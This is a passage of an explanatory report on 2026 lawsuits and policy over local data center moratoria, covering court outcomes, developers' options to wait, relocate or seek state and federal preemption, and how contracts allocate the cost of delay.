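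Senators have proposed a one-year statewide moratorium and separate bills that would set stricter requirements for projects. On June 23, three Republican senators joined residents and local officials at a rally for a pause, according to *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push* (Davidson, 2026). Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, has supported attracting data centers, so she could veto a bill even if it passed both chambers.

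State bills to regulate or pause data centers were still pending in late August. Any that do not pass by the end of 2026 will lapse with the two-year legislative session, and the House package would expire three months later even if it passed. Developers planning a Michigan project for 2027 therefore have more reason to follow the township boards than the legislature.

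## Suing over a moratorium, and what courts decided in 2026

By early December 2026, judges outside Michigan had ruled in at least four lawsuits that developers brought against data center moratoria. Developers won in North Carolina and California, and local governments won in Tennessee and Missouri. In a fifth case, a Texas county repealed its moratorium before a judge ruled. Other developers had sued over permanent bans or the handling of their applications. A judge in Hood County, Texas, dismissed one of those suits in July, and no final decision had been reported in the others.

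A developer can ask a court to strike down a moratorium for everyone, exempt its project, or make the local government compensate it for losses. Demands for money get the most attention because they are so large, but both reported victories were about lifting the moratorium.

### Hill County, Texas: a repeal before any ruling

Hill County, north of Waco, voted 3 to 2 on May 12, 2026, to adopt a one-year moratorium on data center construction in unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city. Shane Brassell, the county judge (in Texas, the elected head of a county's governing board), knew of at least eight planned data centers, but only because he had heard about farmers selling their land. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that developers did not have to disclose their plans to the county.

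RCM Hill, a Texas developer, sued in federal court 15 days later. It planned a 1,235-megawatt campus and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It said it had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project.

The company's best evidence was what the commissioners said. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), Brassell said "it's illegal" during the public hearing, commissioner Jim Holcomb said "it's against the law", and both then voted for the pause. County attorney David Holmes had told them they could revise the measure however they wanted, but he did not believe they had the authority to enact it.

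RCM Hill mainly argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and that the state has never given them the power to halt development. In *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expected this to be "perhaps the strongest line of attack" against county regulation in Texas. RCM Hill also claimed that the county had taken its property, denied it due process and interfered with its contracts. It sought $100 million in damages.

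The takings claim was much weaker. Most of the land was appraised at about $7,100 an acre as farmland, but RCM Hill had agreed to pay roughly $100,000. It reasoned that without data centers its contracts were worth less than nothing. That would be a fair way to value the contracts under a permanent ban, but the moratorium was due to end in a year, and under *Tahoe-Sierra* a court would also have counted the land's value afterward. RCM Hill also had not yet bought the land, so it was asking for more than 100 times what it had spent.

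RCM Hill's stronger argument that delay would hurt it concerned the electric grid. The Texas grid operator was preparing Batch Zero, a one-time study to allocate transmission capacity to large new users. To stay in the study, RCM Hill had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval or needed none. It had been relying on a letter from Brassell confirming that the county had no zoning and required no building permit. The company said it could not attest to this while the moratorium lasted, and that missing the study would set the project back by a year or more. It also said that talks with possible tenants had stopped and that lenders had lost interest. No court tested these claims, but a pause of a few weeks could delay a project for much longer if it made the developer miss a deadline like this one.

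The commissioners voted unanimously on June 4 to rescind the moratorium, eight days after the company sued. They had adopted it 23 days earlier, although WilmerHale describes the interval as two weeks. The checklist that replaced the moratorium asks developers of large industrial projects to report expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify nearby residents and local media, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*.

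The lawsuit continued after the repeal. According to Lakelander (2026), Holmes told commissioners on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but that RCM Hill had not indicated it would drop the case. The company withdrew the suit by mid-August, after the county agreed to pay $100,000 for the company's attorney fees, or 0.1% of what it had demanded.

Public Citizen's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County* quotes Adrian Shelley, the advocacy group's Texas director, who called the suit a "bullying tactic" and blamed state leaders for leaving the county without help. Brassell told KXXV, a local television station, that the case felt like a loss "in many ways" but had revealed several projects the county hadn't known about. Resident Linda Pauley thought the county could have avoided the suit by copying Van Zandt County's February moratorium on green energy projects.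 That seems doubtful, since the Texas attorney general concluded in 2023 that a court would likely find a county's pause on solar farms invalid.

No judge ruled, so the case settles nothing about the powers of Texas counties. Even so, Arauz Peña (2026) described in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* how developers' legal challenges were making it harder for other communities in the region to slow construction.

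A moratorium in Logan County, Illinois, also ended without a court ruling. The county board approved a 12-month pause in May, and the state's attorney, the county's elected lawyer, then declared it invalid. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reported in July that the county could vote as soon as August on the land-use applications for a $5 billion data center planned by Hut 8. In both counties, the local government's own lawyer doubted the moratorium. A letter to the county attorney may therefore help a developer more than a lawsuit would, and it costs much less.

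### Chatham County, North Carolina: a permit issued before the pause

Eco TIP West owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres in Chatham County, on land zoned for heavy industry. It wants to build a 750-megawatt data center there, partly for mining cryptocurrency, and says it has spent more than $11 million on the project.

Its case depends heavily on the events of October 29 and 30, 2025. The utility Duke Energy would not keep the project in line for power without proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, the company's attorney warned the county that the deadline was 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued a document that day stating that the zoning allowed data processing by right if the site had public water and sewer service. The next day, the planning director confirmed that the site qualified.

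On February 11, 2026, Chatham County's commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium on permits for data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining in unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). Eco TIP asked for an exemption at the hearing and again in a letter to the county attorney. The county refused without explaining why, according to Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 23.

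The company made seven claims. The most important were that the county had broken the state's rules for adopting a moratorium, and that the project was exempt anyway because it already had a vested right. Eco TIP also invoked North Carolina's permit choice rule and a state limit on "down-zoning", or cutting back what owners may do with their land. It sought damages for an alleged violation of its right to due process.

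Much of the dispute depended on whether the October document was a development permit. The county had titled it a "Zoning Interpretation" but given it a permit number. Eco TIP called it a development permit, which would bring the project within the exemptions in state law, and said nobody had appealed it within the 30 days allowed. The county could reasonably reply that it had only answered a zoning question and had not approved any plans. The cryptocurrency business gave the county another possible argument, because the moratorium treats mining as a separate land use that needs its own rules, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

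Eco TIP also alleged that officials had met with opponents behind closed doors before January 20 and decided to stop all data centers. It made that allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove. The company had asked for officials' emails and texts in March and was still waiting for them when it sued.

In September, a state judge ruled for Eco TIP (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). Law360 described the ruling as an exemption in its headline but as a rejection of the moratorium in its summary. An exemption would help only Eco TIP and leave other developers in the county waiting until February 2027, when WFAE (2026) expected the moratorium to expire.

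Within weeks of the Chatham ruling, commissioners in Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium after their attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). The timing suggests that the ruling had some influence, but state law requires so much of a moratorium that the attorney had reason to worry anyway.

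On October 28, Chatham County board chair Amanda Robertson joined environmental activists in asking Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium. Taylor (2026) reported in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that the organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make the request, with Forsyth among the earlier five.

### Imperial County, California: no immediate threat

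Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing plans a 330-megawatt data center of nearly a million square feet near the city of Imperial. It would be the largest in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). The county imposed an emergency freeze on new data centers, saying it needed time to study the effects of large ones.

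The developer challenged the freeze, arguing that community opposition was not the current and immediate threat that California requires for an urgency ordinance. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified the freeze, according to WilmerHale. In September, the court struck down the freeze because the county had not provided enough evidence of a threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

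The result is consistent with the earlier decision against Huntington Park's pause on charter schools. It shows the risk of using a California urgency ordinance mainly to allow time for a study.

The county is preparing a new moratorium to address the court's concerns, but it may find an emergency even harder to prove the second time. A judge in a separate case ruled that the project needs a full environmental review before it can go ahead, so the county won't have to approve the data center soon. The county may also run into the state's limit on repeat urgency ordinances, though it could argue that the limit shouldn't apply when a court has struck down the first one. It could avoid both problems by changing its permanent zoning through the ordinary process, which takes longer but doesn't require an emergency.

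### Nashville and Greene County: defeats for developers

DC BLOX, an Atlanta developer with a project near Nashville's zoo, sued the city's Metro government after the Metro Council adopted a moratorium on data center permits. A federal judge "largely dismissed" the suit in early October, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*.

One reason for the dismissal was that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about the kind of property interest it was claiming, as reported in Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Most constitutional claims against a moratorium depend on such an interest, because the Constitution protects people from losing property without due process or compensation. A developer must therefore first say what property it has. It might own the land, hold an issued permit or have a vested right to build. A hope of receiving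 a permit that officials are free to refuse usually doesn't count. If the complaint is inconsistent about this, the judge can't tell what the city is supposed to have taken.

The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so DC BLOX may correct the problem and sue again. The city's win doesn't establish that the moratorium is constitutional.

In Greene County, Missouri, a company connected to the developer Trent Overhue asked a court for an injunction to stop the county from enforcing its moratorium. The company argued that the pause was hurting its business and suggested that the pause was illegal. The court refused, Drew (2026) reported on November 10 in *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*.

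Courts usually grant an injunction early in a case only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. A county can often answer a general complaint about lost business by pointing out that a court could award damages after a trial. A developer has a stronger case for urgency if it can't recover from missing a fixed deadline, such as the one RCM Hill faced for the Texas grid study. A developer that is denied an early injunction can still win the lawsuit.

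### Lawsuits over bans, limits and reviews

The case most likely to test vested rights next is in Trenton, Ohio. On November 3, about 80% of voters there approved Issue 17, which amended the city charter to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The planned Prologis data center would draw 250 megawatts. On November 12, the company sued the city in federal court, calling the amendment unconstitutional and the data center "vested, permitted and substantially constructed", according to Giella.

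Prologis says it has invested more than $42 million in construction and other development costs. It also holds the zoning certificate and later permits from the city. If those facts are correct, the company would have a good claim to a vested right even in states that require a permit, spending and actual construction. Eco TIP relied heavily on a zoning document whose legal status was open to dispute, though it also cited other county permits and its $11 million in spending. A popular vote can change a city's rules for future projects, but it does not by itself cancel rights that an owner already holds.

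Residents have challenged the project's approvals. On November 9, three days before Prologis sued, their attorneys demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. The city said it would defend itself against the lawsuit and was still reviewing the residents' demand. Its position is awkward because its own staff approved the project, and it now has to defend the voter-passed limit against that project.

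The developers in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided this kind of dispute by submitting their plans before the city adopted stricter data center rules in October. Rob Melosky, who chairs the planning commission, said at the November hearing that the commission had to judge the plans under the old ordinance, and it approved them. One of the developers, Boyle Construction, said it would still try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible.

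New Jersey's lawsuits concern bans on data centers. National Land Developers sued Andover Township in July. Officials there had banned data centers only months after moving to allow one on an industrial site. The company called the reversal arbitrary and said it "does not constitute sound planning". Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes he had been "naive" about how residents would react, and that no amount of money was worth the division if a project caused that much screaming.

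The developer could quote that remark as evidence that the township changed its zoning because of the shouting. The remark probably wouldn't be enough to overturn the change, since New Jersey courts generally uphold a zoning change if its merits are debatable, and residents had raised concerns about noise, power and water that a township may lawfully consider. Walsh expected the case to take six months to a year, so a decision may not come until 2027. Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, also faces a lawsuit. As of August, these were the only two suits against the more than 25 New Jersey municipalities that had banned data centers.

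Developer Brian O'Neill sued Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, to get more time for the township's review of his data center applications. On August 12, a Montgomery County judge barred the township from acting further on them until a hearing, according to 6abc Philadelphia's *Developer sues Upper Merion Twp. as court halts action* (2026). The order prevented a presentation that night that could have led to a planning commission vote. The case did not involve a moratorium, and the order did not decide who was right, but it shows that a delay sometimes helps the developer. The postponement kept the applications pending, and Pennsylvania law may protect them from later zoning changes. A vote against O'Neill could have ended them.

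### State-law claims and constitutional claims compared

The table groups the main arguments in these cases by the kind of law they rely on. A dash means that claims of that kind were not prominent in accounts of the case.

| Place and measure | State-law claims | Federal constitutional claims | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas: one-year pause | County lacked the power | Taking; due process | County repealed the pause and paid $100,000; no ruling |
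| Chatham County, N.C.: one-year pause | Faulty procedure; vested right; exemption | Due process | Judge exempted the developer |
| Imperial County, Calif.: emergency freeze | No current and immediate threat | — | Court struck down the freeze |
| Nashville: pause on permits | — | Claims based on a property interest | Judge dismissed most of the suit; developer may refile |
| Greene County, Mo.: pause | Pause alleged to be illegal | — | Court denied an injunction |
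| Trenton, Ohio: 25-megawatt limit | Vested right | Charter amendment unconstitutional | Pending; filed November 12 |
| Andover, N.J.: ban | Arbitrary change of zoning | — | Pending in August |
| Upper Merion, Pa.: application review | More time for review | — | Judge halted township action until a hearing |

State-law claims have done better so far than federal constitutional claims. In Imperial County, the developer won because of a requirement in a California statute. In Chatham County, the judge gave Eco TIP an exemption under North Carolina's moratorium statute. No court ruled on RCM Hill's argument about county power, but the county's attorney had accepted it before the vote. None of the reported rulings held that a data center moratorium violated the federal Constitution.

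One reason is that the state-law questions are narrower. A judge can compare an ordinance with a statute to see whether the county identified an immediate threat, or decide whether a document counts as a permit. A developer with a due process claim usually has to persuade the judge that officials had no rational purpose. Developers still bring these claims. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* described a series of federal suits in which developers claimed that moratoria expressly targeted them. In Hawkins, Tennessee, a cryptocurrency mining operation challenged a ban on due process and equal protection grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

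The two kinds of claim are also linked, because state law largely decides whether a developer has a property right for the federal Constitution to protect. Eco TIP used the same October document to claim a vested right under North Carolina law and to argue that the county had violated due process by ignoring it. DC BLOX's case shows the risk of suing in federal court before settling whether the developer has such a right.

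Federal claims can help developers even when they are unlikely to succeed. Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue local governments for damages over constitutional violations, and a related provision lets courts award attorney fees. A rural county can't easily ignore a demand for $100 million, however inflated it is. Hill County's commissioners knew their authority was doubtful when they adopted the moratorium, but they repealed it only after RCM Hill sued. That suggests the threat of damages or legal costs had an effect, although it is unclear how much of the pressure came from the constitutional claims.

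The evidence for the pattern is thin because it consists of four trial-level rulings, split evenly between the two sides, none of which binds courts in other states. The two developers who won sued in North Carolina and California, where statutes set unusually specific requirements for a moratorium. A state-law claim could easily fail in a state whose courts ask only whether a pause was reasonable. In Nashville, the judge found fault with how DC BLOX described its property, so a better complaint might get further. The Greene County developer suggested that the moratorium was illegal but still lost its request for an injunction.

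State-law claims also failed against a county that had no moratorium. In July, a judge in Hood County, Texas, dismissed a suit in which developers sought automatic approval of two data center projects (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The dismissal let the county continue reviewing the projects.

WilmerHale wrote in its summer alert that the early results "may suggest that hastily adopted pauses are legally vulnerable". The later rulings in California and North Carolina fit that view, as does the Hill County case, in which the commissioners acted against their lawyer's advice. But the firm wrote before the decisions in Nashville and Greene County, and in its examples, developers had strong arguments under state law. A moratorium adopted under clear authority, with findings and an exemption for projects that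 already have permits, would be much harder to challenge in court.

### What the winners gained

Eco TIP got its ruling about seven months after Chatham County adopted a 12-month moratorium, so the ruling saved it about five months at most. It had waited ten weeks to sue while it sought an exemption and asked for public records. The case took about five months, even though the state promises expedited review of such challenges. On the same timeline, a six-month moratorium would have expired before the judge ruled.

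The five months saved may not help the data center open sooner, because Duke Energy does not expect to have power for it until between 2028 and 2030. The reason for the exemption may matter more. If the judge recognized a vested right, the project could also be safe from whatever zoning Chatham adopts when the moratorium ends. An exemption only from the moratorium would not give Eco TIP that protection, though the company could still rely on the state's permit choice rule.

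RCM Hill got the fastest result. The repeal came more than 11 months before the moratorium was due to end and five weeks before the company's grid deadline, so it was valuable even with only $100,000 in fees. The company still had to buy the land for over $80 million and post a $61.75 million capacity deposit. Governor Greg Abbott later paused data center approvals across Texas, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that it was unclear whether the order affected RCM Hill's project.

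The developer in Imperial County defeated the moratorium but still cannot build. It has to complete the environmental review, and it has sued the local irrigation district for access to Colorado River water. The court took up to eight weeks after the July hearing to rule, while the first term of a California urgency ordinance is only 45 days. A developer facing a pause that short has little reason to sue just to save time, but may still want a ruling on whether its project can proceed under the old rules.

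## Waiting, moving or seeking a state override, and who pays for the delay

Even successful lawsuits saved developers less than a year, so a developer facing a pause has good reason to consider alternatives to suing. It can wait and help write the new rules, redesign the project, build somewhere else, or ask the state or federal government to override the local limits. How long it can wait depends largely on its contracts for land, equipment, power and construction.

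### Waiting or redesigning

Waiting makes the most sense when the land is cheap to hold and power is years away, as it is for Eco TIP West's project in North Carolina.

A developer can use the pause to influence rules that will outlast it. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, recommends that developers commit to clean energy, take part in lawmaking and run a public affairs campaign. The alert wrongly attributes the old $64 billion estimate to the bans and restrictions of 2026, but its basic advice is sound, because officials who have never regulated a data center need technical information, which developers can supply.

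In Indiana, AI companies and labor unions formed a 20-member alliance to propose statewide rules. In October, Gerber (2026) reported in *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* that the alliance wants tighter rules and more public support, but no moratoria. Uniform rules would help developers plan, and the unions can speak for local workers, which a cloud company can't. Residents may still distrust rules drafted by the companies that have to follow them.

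Taking part is also risky for the developer, because officials may write rules against the plans it reveals. Wixom Industrial One alleges that this happened in Michigan. A developer can reduce the risk by discussing measurable standards, such as noise at the property line, before it submits a detailed layout.

Redesign works best when it addresses a specific objection. Project Jupiter in New Mexico still needed the disputed pipeline after Oracle switched to fuel cells. A smaller project may also fall below a legal threshold, as a 40-megawatt data center would under New York's pause, but shrinking the project would not work for a developer whose tenant wants 300 megawatts.

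### Moving to another jurisdiction

A developer that moves gets away from a hostile board and may find better zoning or an earlier grid connection. Relocations caused by the 2026 pauses are hard to document because a company that withdraws from one county has no reason to announce its replacement site. The clearest successful move was in 2024, when Tract returned to the Phoenix area three months after withdrawing its first proposal.

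Moving a project nearby can fail because neighboring communities follow these proposals and may adopt moratoria before a developer applies. Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, and on June 16 the city of Superior, just across the Wisconsin border, adopted a one-year moratorium. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists other places that acted before they had a project to consider. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

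Moving to another state can also cost a developer its tax break. According to Vorys, Arizona stopped offering new data center tax incentives for three years from July 1, 2026, and Illinois paused new incentive agreements on the same date. A sales tax exemption can save tens of millions of dollars on a large project, so a developer who gives one up to avoid a one-year moratorium could easily lose more than the delay would have cost.

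### Who bears a pause under the contracts

A land option gives a developer the right to buy a site at a set price by a set date, in return for a fee. A moratorium does not normally change the date. Unless the option includes a clause that extends the deadline by the length of the moratorium, the developer must pay for more time, buy land it may be unable to use, or let the option lapse. The developer may still have some bargaining power. RCM Hill had agreed to pay far more than the appraised value for farmland in Texas, and an owner in that position would struggle to find another buyer at the same price.

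Equipment makers usually take deposits and charge for cancellation, so canceling is a serious financial risk on an order as large as the one for Michigan's Saline Township campus. A buyer can limit the loss if it has the right to send the equipment to another site or sell its place in the production line.

Utility agreements are harder to move because they reserve power at one location. They can require deposits, minimum payments and proof of progress by fixed dates. Some deposits, like the one for the Saline campus, are nonrefundable. A contract might extend the deadlines during a local pause without suspending payments, or the reverse, so a developer should check for both.

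Leases create another deadline. If the building is late, the tenant may be entitled to reduced rent, and after a final date it may be able to end the lease. Developers can't count on tenants to wait, though some probably would because so little space is vacant in the main US markets.

Construction contracts often include liquidated damages, a fixed sum that the contractor owes for each day it finishes late. Suppose the sum is $100,000 a day and a pause stops work for 90 days. Without an extension, the contractor would owe $9 million for a delay it didn't cause. If the contract grants an extension but no compensation, the contractor would owe no damages but would still pay for idle crews and rented equipment. If the contract grants both, the developer pays those costs.

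The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advises contractors to negotiate for both. The table, based on the firm's *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*, shows how a pause can fall outside each of the usual clauses.

| Clause | What it can give the contractor | When a pause may fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | More time and money when the work changes | The pause stops work without changing the design |
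| Delay | More time, and sometimes money | The clause covers only delays that the developer caused or could control |
| Force majeure, for events outside both parties' control | Usually time but no money | The event must be unforeseeable, or the clause excludes late government approvals |
| Change in law | More time, and sometimes money | Lawmakers have introduced a moratorium but not passed it |

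The requirement that an event be unforeseeable could defeat many claims. Kilpatrick Townsend counts lawsuits seeking to stop data center construction in 24 states and moratorium bills in 14 legislatures. A contractor signing in late 2026 would have trouble arguing that a pause was unforeseeable. The exclusion for late approvals is also a risk, because many moratoria work by stopping officials from issuing approvals. A change-in-law clause may avoid both problems, but its definition of "law" should include local resolutions and governors' orders as well as statutes.

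Kilpatrick Townsend also warns that the clauses can contradict each other. If a contract lists moratoria both under force majeure, which gives only more time, and under a delay clause that gives time and money, the parties will probably dispute which applies. The firm is writing for contractors, whereas a developer would want to give the contractor more time but no extra payment. Since neither side caused the pause, letting each bear its own costs is a reasonable compromise.

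These clauses matter most once construction has begun, but most moratoria affect projects before then. K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines* (2026) identifies early-stage projects as the ones Hill County's pause put at risk. It warns that standard force majeure and material adverse change clauses may not fit this kind of opposition. A material adverse change clause lets a buyer, investor or lender withdraw if something seriously reduces the deal's value. If the clause does not mention moratoria, the parties may disagree over whether a one-year pause is serious enough.

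Several parties may also want compensation from the government. The landowner loses a sale, the developer loses time, and an investor may have paid for both. In its later alert on the Hill County lawsuit, K&L Gates advises them to agree in advance on who owns and controls any claim. Otherwise a landowner might settle with a county while the developer still wants to pursue the claim. Foreign investors may have stronger protection under an investment treaty, but they generally need to structure the deal to qualify before a dispute becomes reasonably foreseeable. With several hundred pauses already in place, a government could argue that it is too late to do this for many sites.

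### A hypothetical choice in dollars

The following example is invented, and it simplifies the timing by assuming that the community decides on the project as soon as the pause ends. A developer faces a 12-month moratorium. Holding the site costs $1 million a month:

- $150,000 to extend the land option
- $300,000 to finance a $40 million utility deposit at 9% a year
- $350,000 to store and finance equipment
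- $200,000 for staff, consultants and lawyers

A lawsuit would cost $1.5 million and have a 40% chance of ending the pause after six months. Starting elsewhere would cost $24 million: $10 million in deposits and engineering that the developer can't transfer, $5 million for new land rights and studies, and 18 months of work at $500,000 a month. If the community refused the project after the pause, the developer would have to pay this $24 million anyway.

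Waiting costs the developer $12 million, plus another $24 million if the project is refused. At a 20% chance of refusal, the expected cost is $16.8 million. Suing has a 40% chance of saving six months, which lowers the average holding cost to $9.6 million. Legal fees and the same risk of refusal bring the expected total to $15.9 million.

| Situation | Wait | Sue | Move now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of refusal | $16.8 million | $15.9 million | $24 million |
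| 60% chance of refusal | $26.4 million | $25.5 million | $24 million |
| 20% chance, but the lawsuit raises it to 30% | $16.8 million | $18.3 million | $24 million |
| 20% chance, but a ruling takes nine months | $16.8 million | $17.1 million | $24 million |
| 20% chance, and the developer loses a tenant worth $50 million if it has no approval by month nine | $66.8 million | $49.9 million | $74 million |

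Moving is cheaper than waiting only if the chance of refusal is above 50%. NOTUS's *Trump Is Losing the Battle With Public Opinion on Data Centers* puts the chance of cancellation for a locally opposed project at roughly 50%, which is about the break-even point, so a developer needs a better estimate for its own site, starting with whether the project needs a rezoning and how the board members have voted. The developer should also allow for the risk of failure at the new site. If that risk raises the average cost of moving to $30 million, the break-even chance of refusal rises to 60%.

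In the first row of the table, suing has an advantage of only $900,000. That advantage disappears if the lawsuit makes refusal even four percentage points more likely, or if the ruling takes longer than about eight months. But a fixed deadline can outweigh both risks. Losing the tenant costs so much that suing becomes the best choice by almost $17 million, even though the developer will probably lose the case. A lawsuit that also protected the project from the new rules would be worth more than the table shows.

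### Asking the state to override local limits

A state override could lift local moratoria without a lawsuit, and it would apply to every site in the state. The main argument for it is that each community has a reason to refuse a data center even if the region needs the capacity, because the noise and traffic affect neighbors while the computing serves customers far away. Uniform rules would also spare developers from studying a different ordinance in every township.

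The housing industry has used this argument successfully, and several states now limit local governments' power to refuse new homes. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that the strategy is unlikely to work for data centers. State officials tend to favor housing more than local officials do, but governors who once welcomed data centers have joined the local opposition.

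West Virginia's 2025 law is the clearest override. Besides barring local limits, it sends most data center tax revenue to the state, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A county can therefore end up with the noise and traffic but only a minority of the revenue, and it has no power to refuse a project. State Senate President Randy Smith has said some legislators want to restore local control, but Governor Patrick Morrisey opposes reopening the law. Developers who rely on the override run the risk that a later legislature will repeal it.

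The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* says several states have limited local regulation of data centers, but names only West Virginia. Bommarito counted just one state with preemption aimed at a particular sector in April 2026. MultiState reports that the Virginia legislature's audit commission found no "compelling reason for a state role" in local approval decisions. That finding carries some weight because Virginia has the most experience with data centers.

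Other states have strengthened local control. South Dakota's March 2026 law, SB 135, preserves local governments' authority to limit or prohibit data centers, according to a white paper by McGuireWoods (2026). An opinion article in the Washington Examiner praised the state for setting common rules on costs without freezing the industry. Pennsylvania's governor went further in August by making local consent a condition of state permits. South Dakota's law shows that a state can set uniform standards and still let towns refuse data centers, which weakens the case for preemption.

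State power can also work against a community that wants data centers. Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. After Governor Tina Kotek paused data center permits statewide, the city council declared a state of emergency in October over the threatened loss of tax revenue. Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reported that the resolution authorized the city manager to seek legal remedies. City staff said budget reserves were healthy, but the pause could complicate a bond for a new police station.

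### Federal lobbying and federal land

The number of companies and groups that reported lobbying on data centers doubled in a year, according to *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026). In October, OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank formed the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

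President Trump supports that goal, but his orders have not overridden local zoning. His July 2025 order speeds up federal permits for large data centers, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. MultiState notes that the order leaves state permits and local land use rules in place. A December 2025 order called for a federal law to preempt state AI laws, but exempted data center laws. The same order threatened to withhold funding from states with burdensome AI laws and did not repeat the exemption, so it is not entirely clear whether that threat extends to data center laws.

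Congress could also override local bans. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told Bloomberg Law that data centers were "too important" not to build, and the article cited gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal preemption. A federal commission approves the routes of interstate gas pipelines, and its approval overrides conflicting local zoning. Reason cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which lets local governments decide where cell towers go but stops them from prohibiting wireless service altogether. A similar law for data centers could allow strict siting rules while forbidding total bans. The case for preemption is weaker for data centers, though, because a pipeline has to cross particular places to reach its customers and a phone needs a tower nearby, while a data center can often serve the same customers from another county.

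That weakness helps opponents of an override, who come from both left and right. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to keep permits under state and local control and to bar presidents from using emergency powers to override zoning. The Blaze's *Big Tech colonization is real*, a conservative opinion article, argues that profits leave town while the costs stay, and that zoning meetings are among the last places where residents can stop a project. The self-government argument is strongest when a town decides about its own land and water. It would weaken if so many towns refused that a whole region ran short of capacity, but record construction in early 2026 suggests that had not happened yet.

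The main measures had these results:

| Measure | Effect on local limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia law, 2025 | Bars local limits on major data centers | Law |
| South Dakota SB 135, 2026 | Protects local power to limit or ban | Law |
| Trump's order of July 2025 | None on zoning; speeds up federal permits | Issued |
| AI moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill | Would have blocked local limits on AI data centers | Passed the House but did not become law |
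| Local Control Protection Act, H.R. 9262 | Would restrict developers' lawsuits over local refusals | Introduced June 11, 2026 |
| Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act, H.R. 10119 | Would stop federal agencies from overriding zoning on nonfederal land | Sent to committee August 20, 2026 |

The description of the 2025 House provision comes from *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, which opposes the provision. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reported that H.R. 9262 would also require developers to file a community benefit agreement to receive federal tax incentives. Republicans introduced both 2026 bills, so the president cannot assume his own party would vote for an override. The House passed a data center bill in September, but News From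 The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) describes it as a measure about who pays for the centers' electricity.

For now, the federal government can get around local zoning more directly by offering its own land. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on that land, though a private tenant's position is less certain. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, while assuming that federal law displaced state land use planning.

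On March 26, 2026, the Army chose Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah for its first hyperscale data centers built and run by civilians. The Washington Times (2026) reported that private companies will pay for construction. In June, the Bureau of Land Management approved its first AI data center, on 81 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. The approval led to a legal battle, according to *Trump administration repurposes federal land*. Developers can therefore still face lawsuits over projects on federal land, and political support is not guaranteed. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, who backs the president's AI policy, told Cowboy State Daily that such development should not happen without local involvement (*Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers*, 2026).

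The Army has since offered land on nine more bases, with 25-year leases and proposals due by January 18, 2027. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will reject plans for a data center without a power plant. A power plant could reduce a project's dependence on the local grid, but the developer would have to finance it and get permits for it. Moving to a base would therefore rarely save time for a company trying to avoid a one-year zoning pause.

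## Preparing for nuisance claims by neighbors

Neighbors can sue a data center after it opens, even if the developer defeated the moratorium and holds every permit. Liskow & Lewis, a law firm with many energy clients on the Gulf Coast, warned of this in *Data Centers Are The New Industrial Neighbors* (Mims, 2026), an alert published on February 3, 2026, days after New Orleans adopted its pause. Mims pointed out that lawyers already knew the city's concerns about noise, diesel generators, water and power from fights over refineries, pipelines and landfills. Mims predicted that the first private lawsuits would be for nuisance, and that claims of toxic exposure would come later, if at all.

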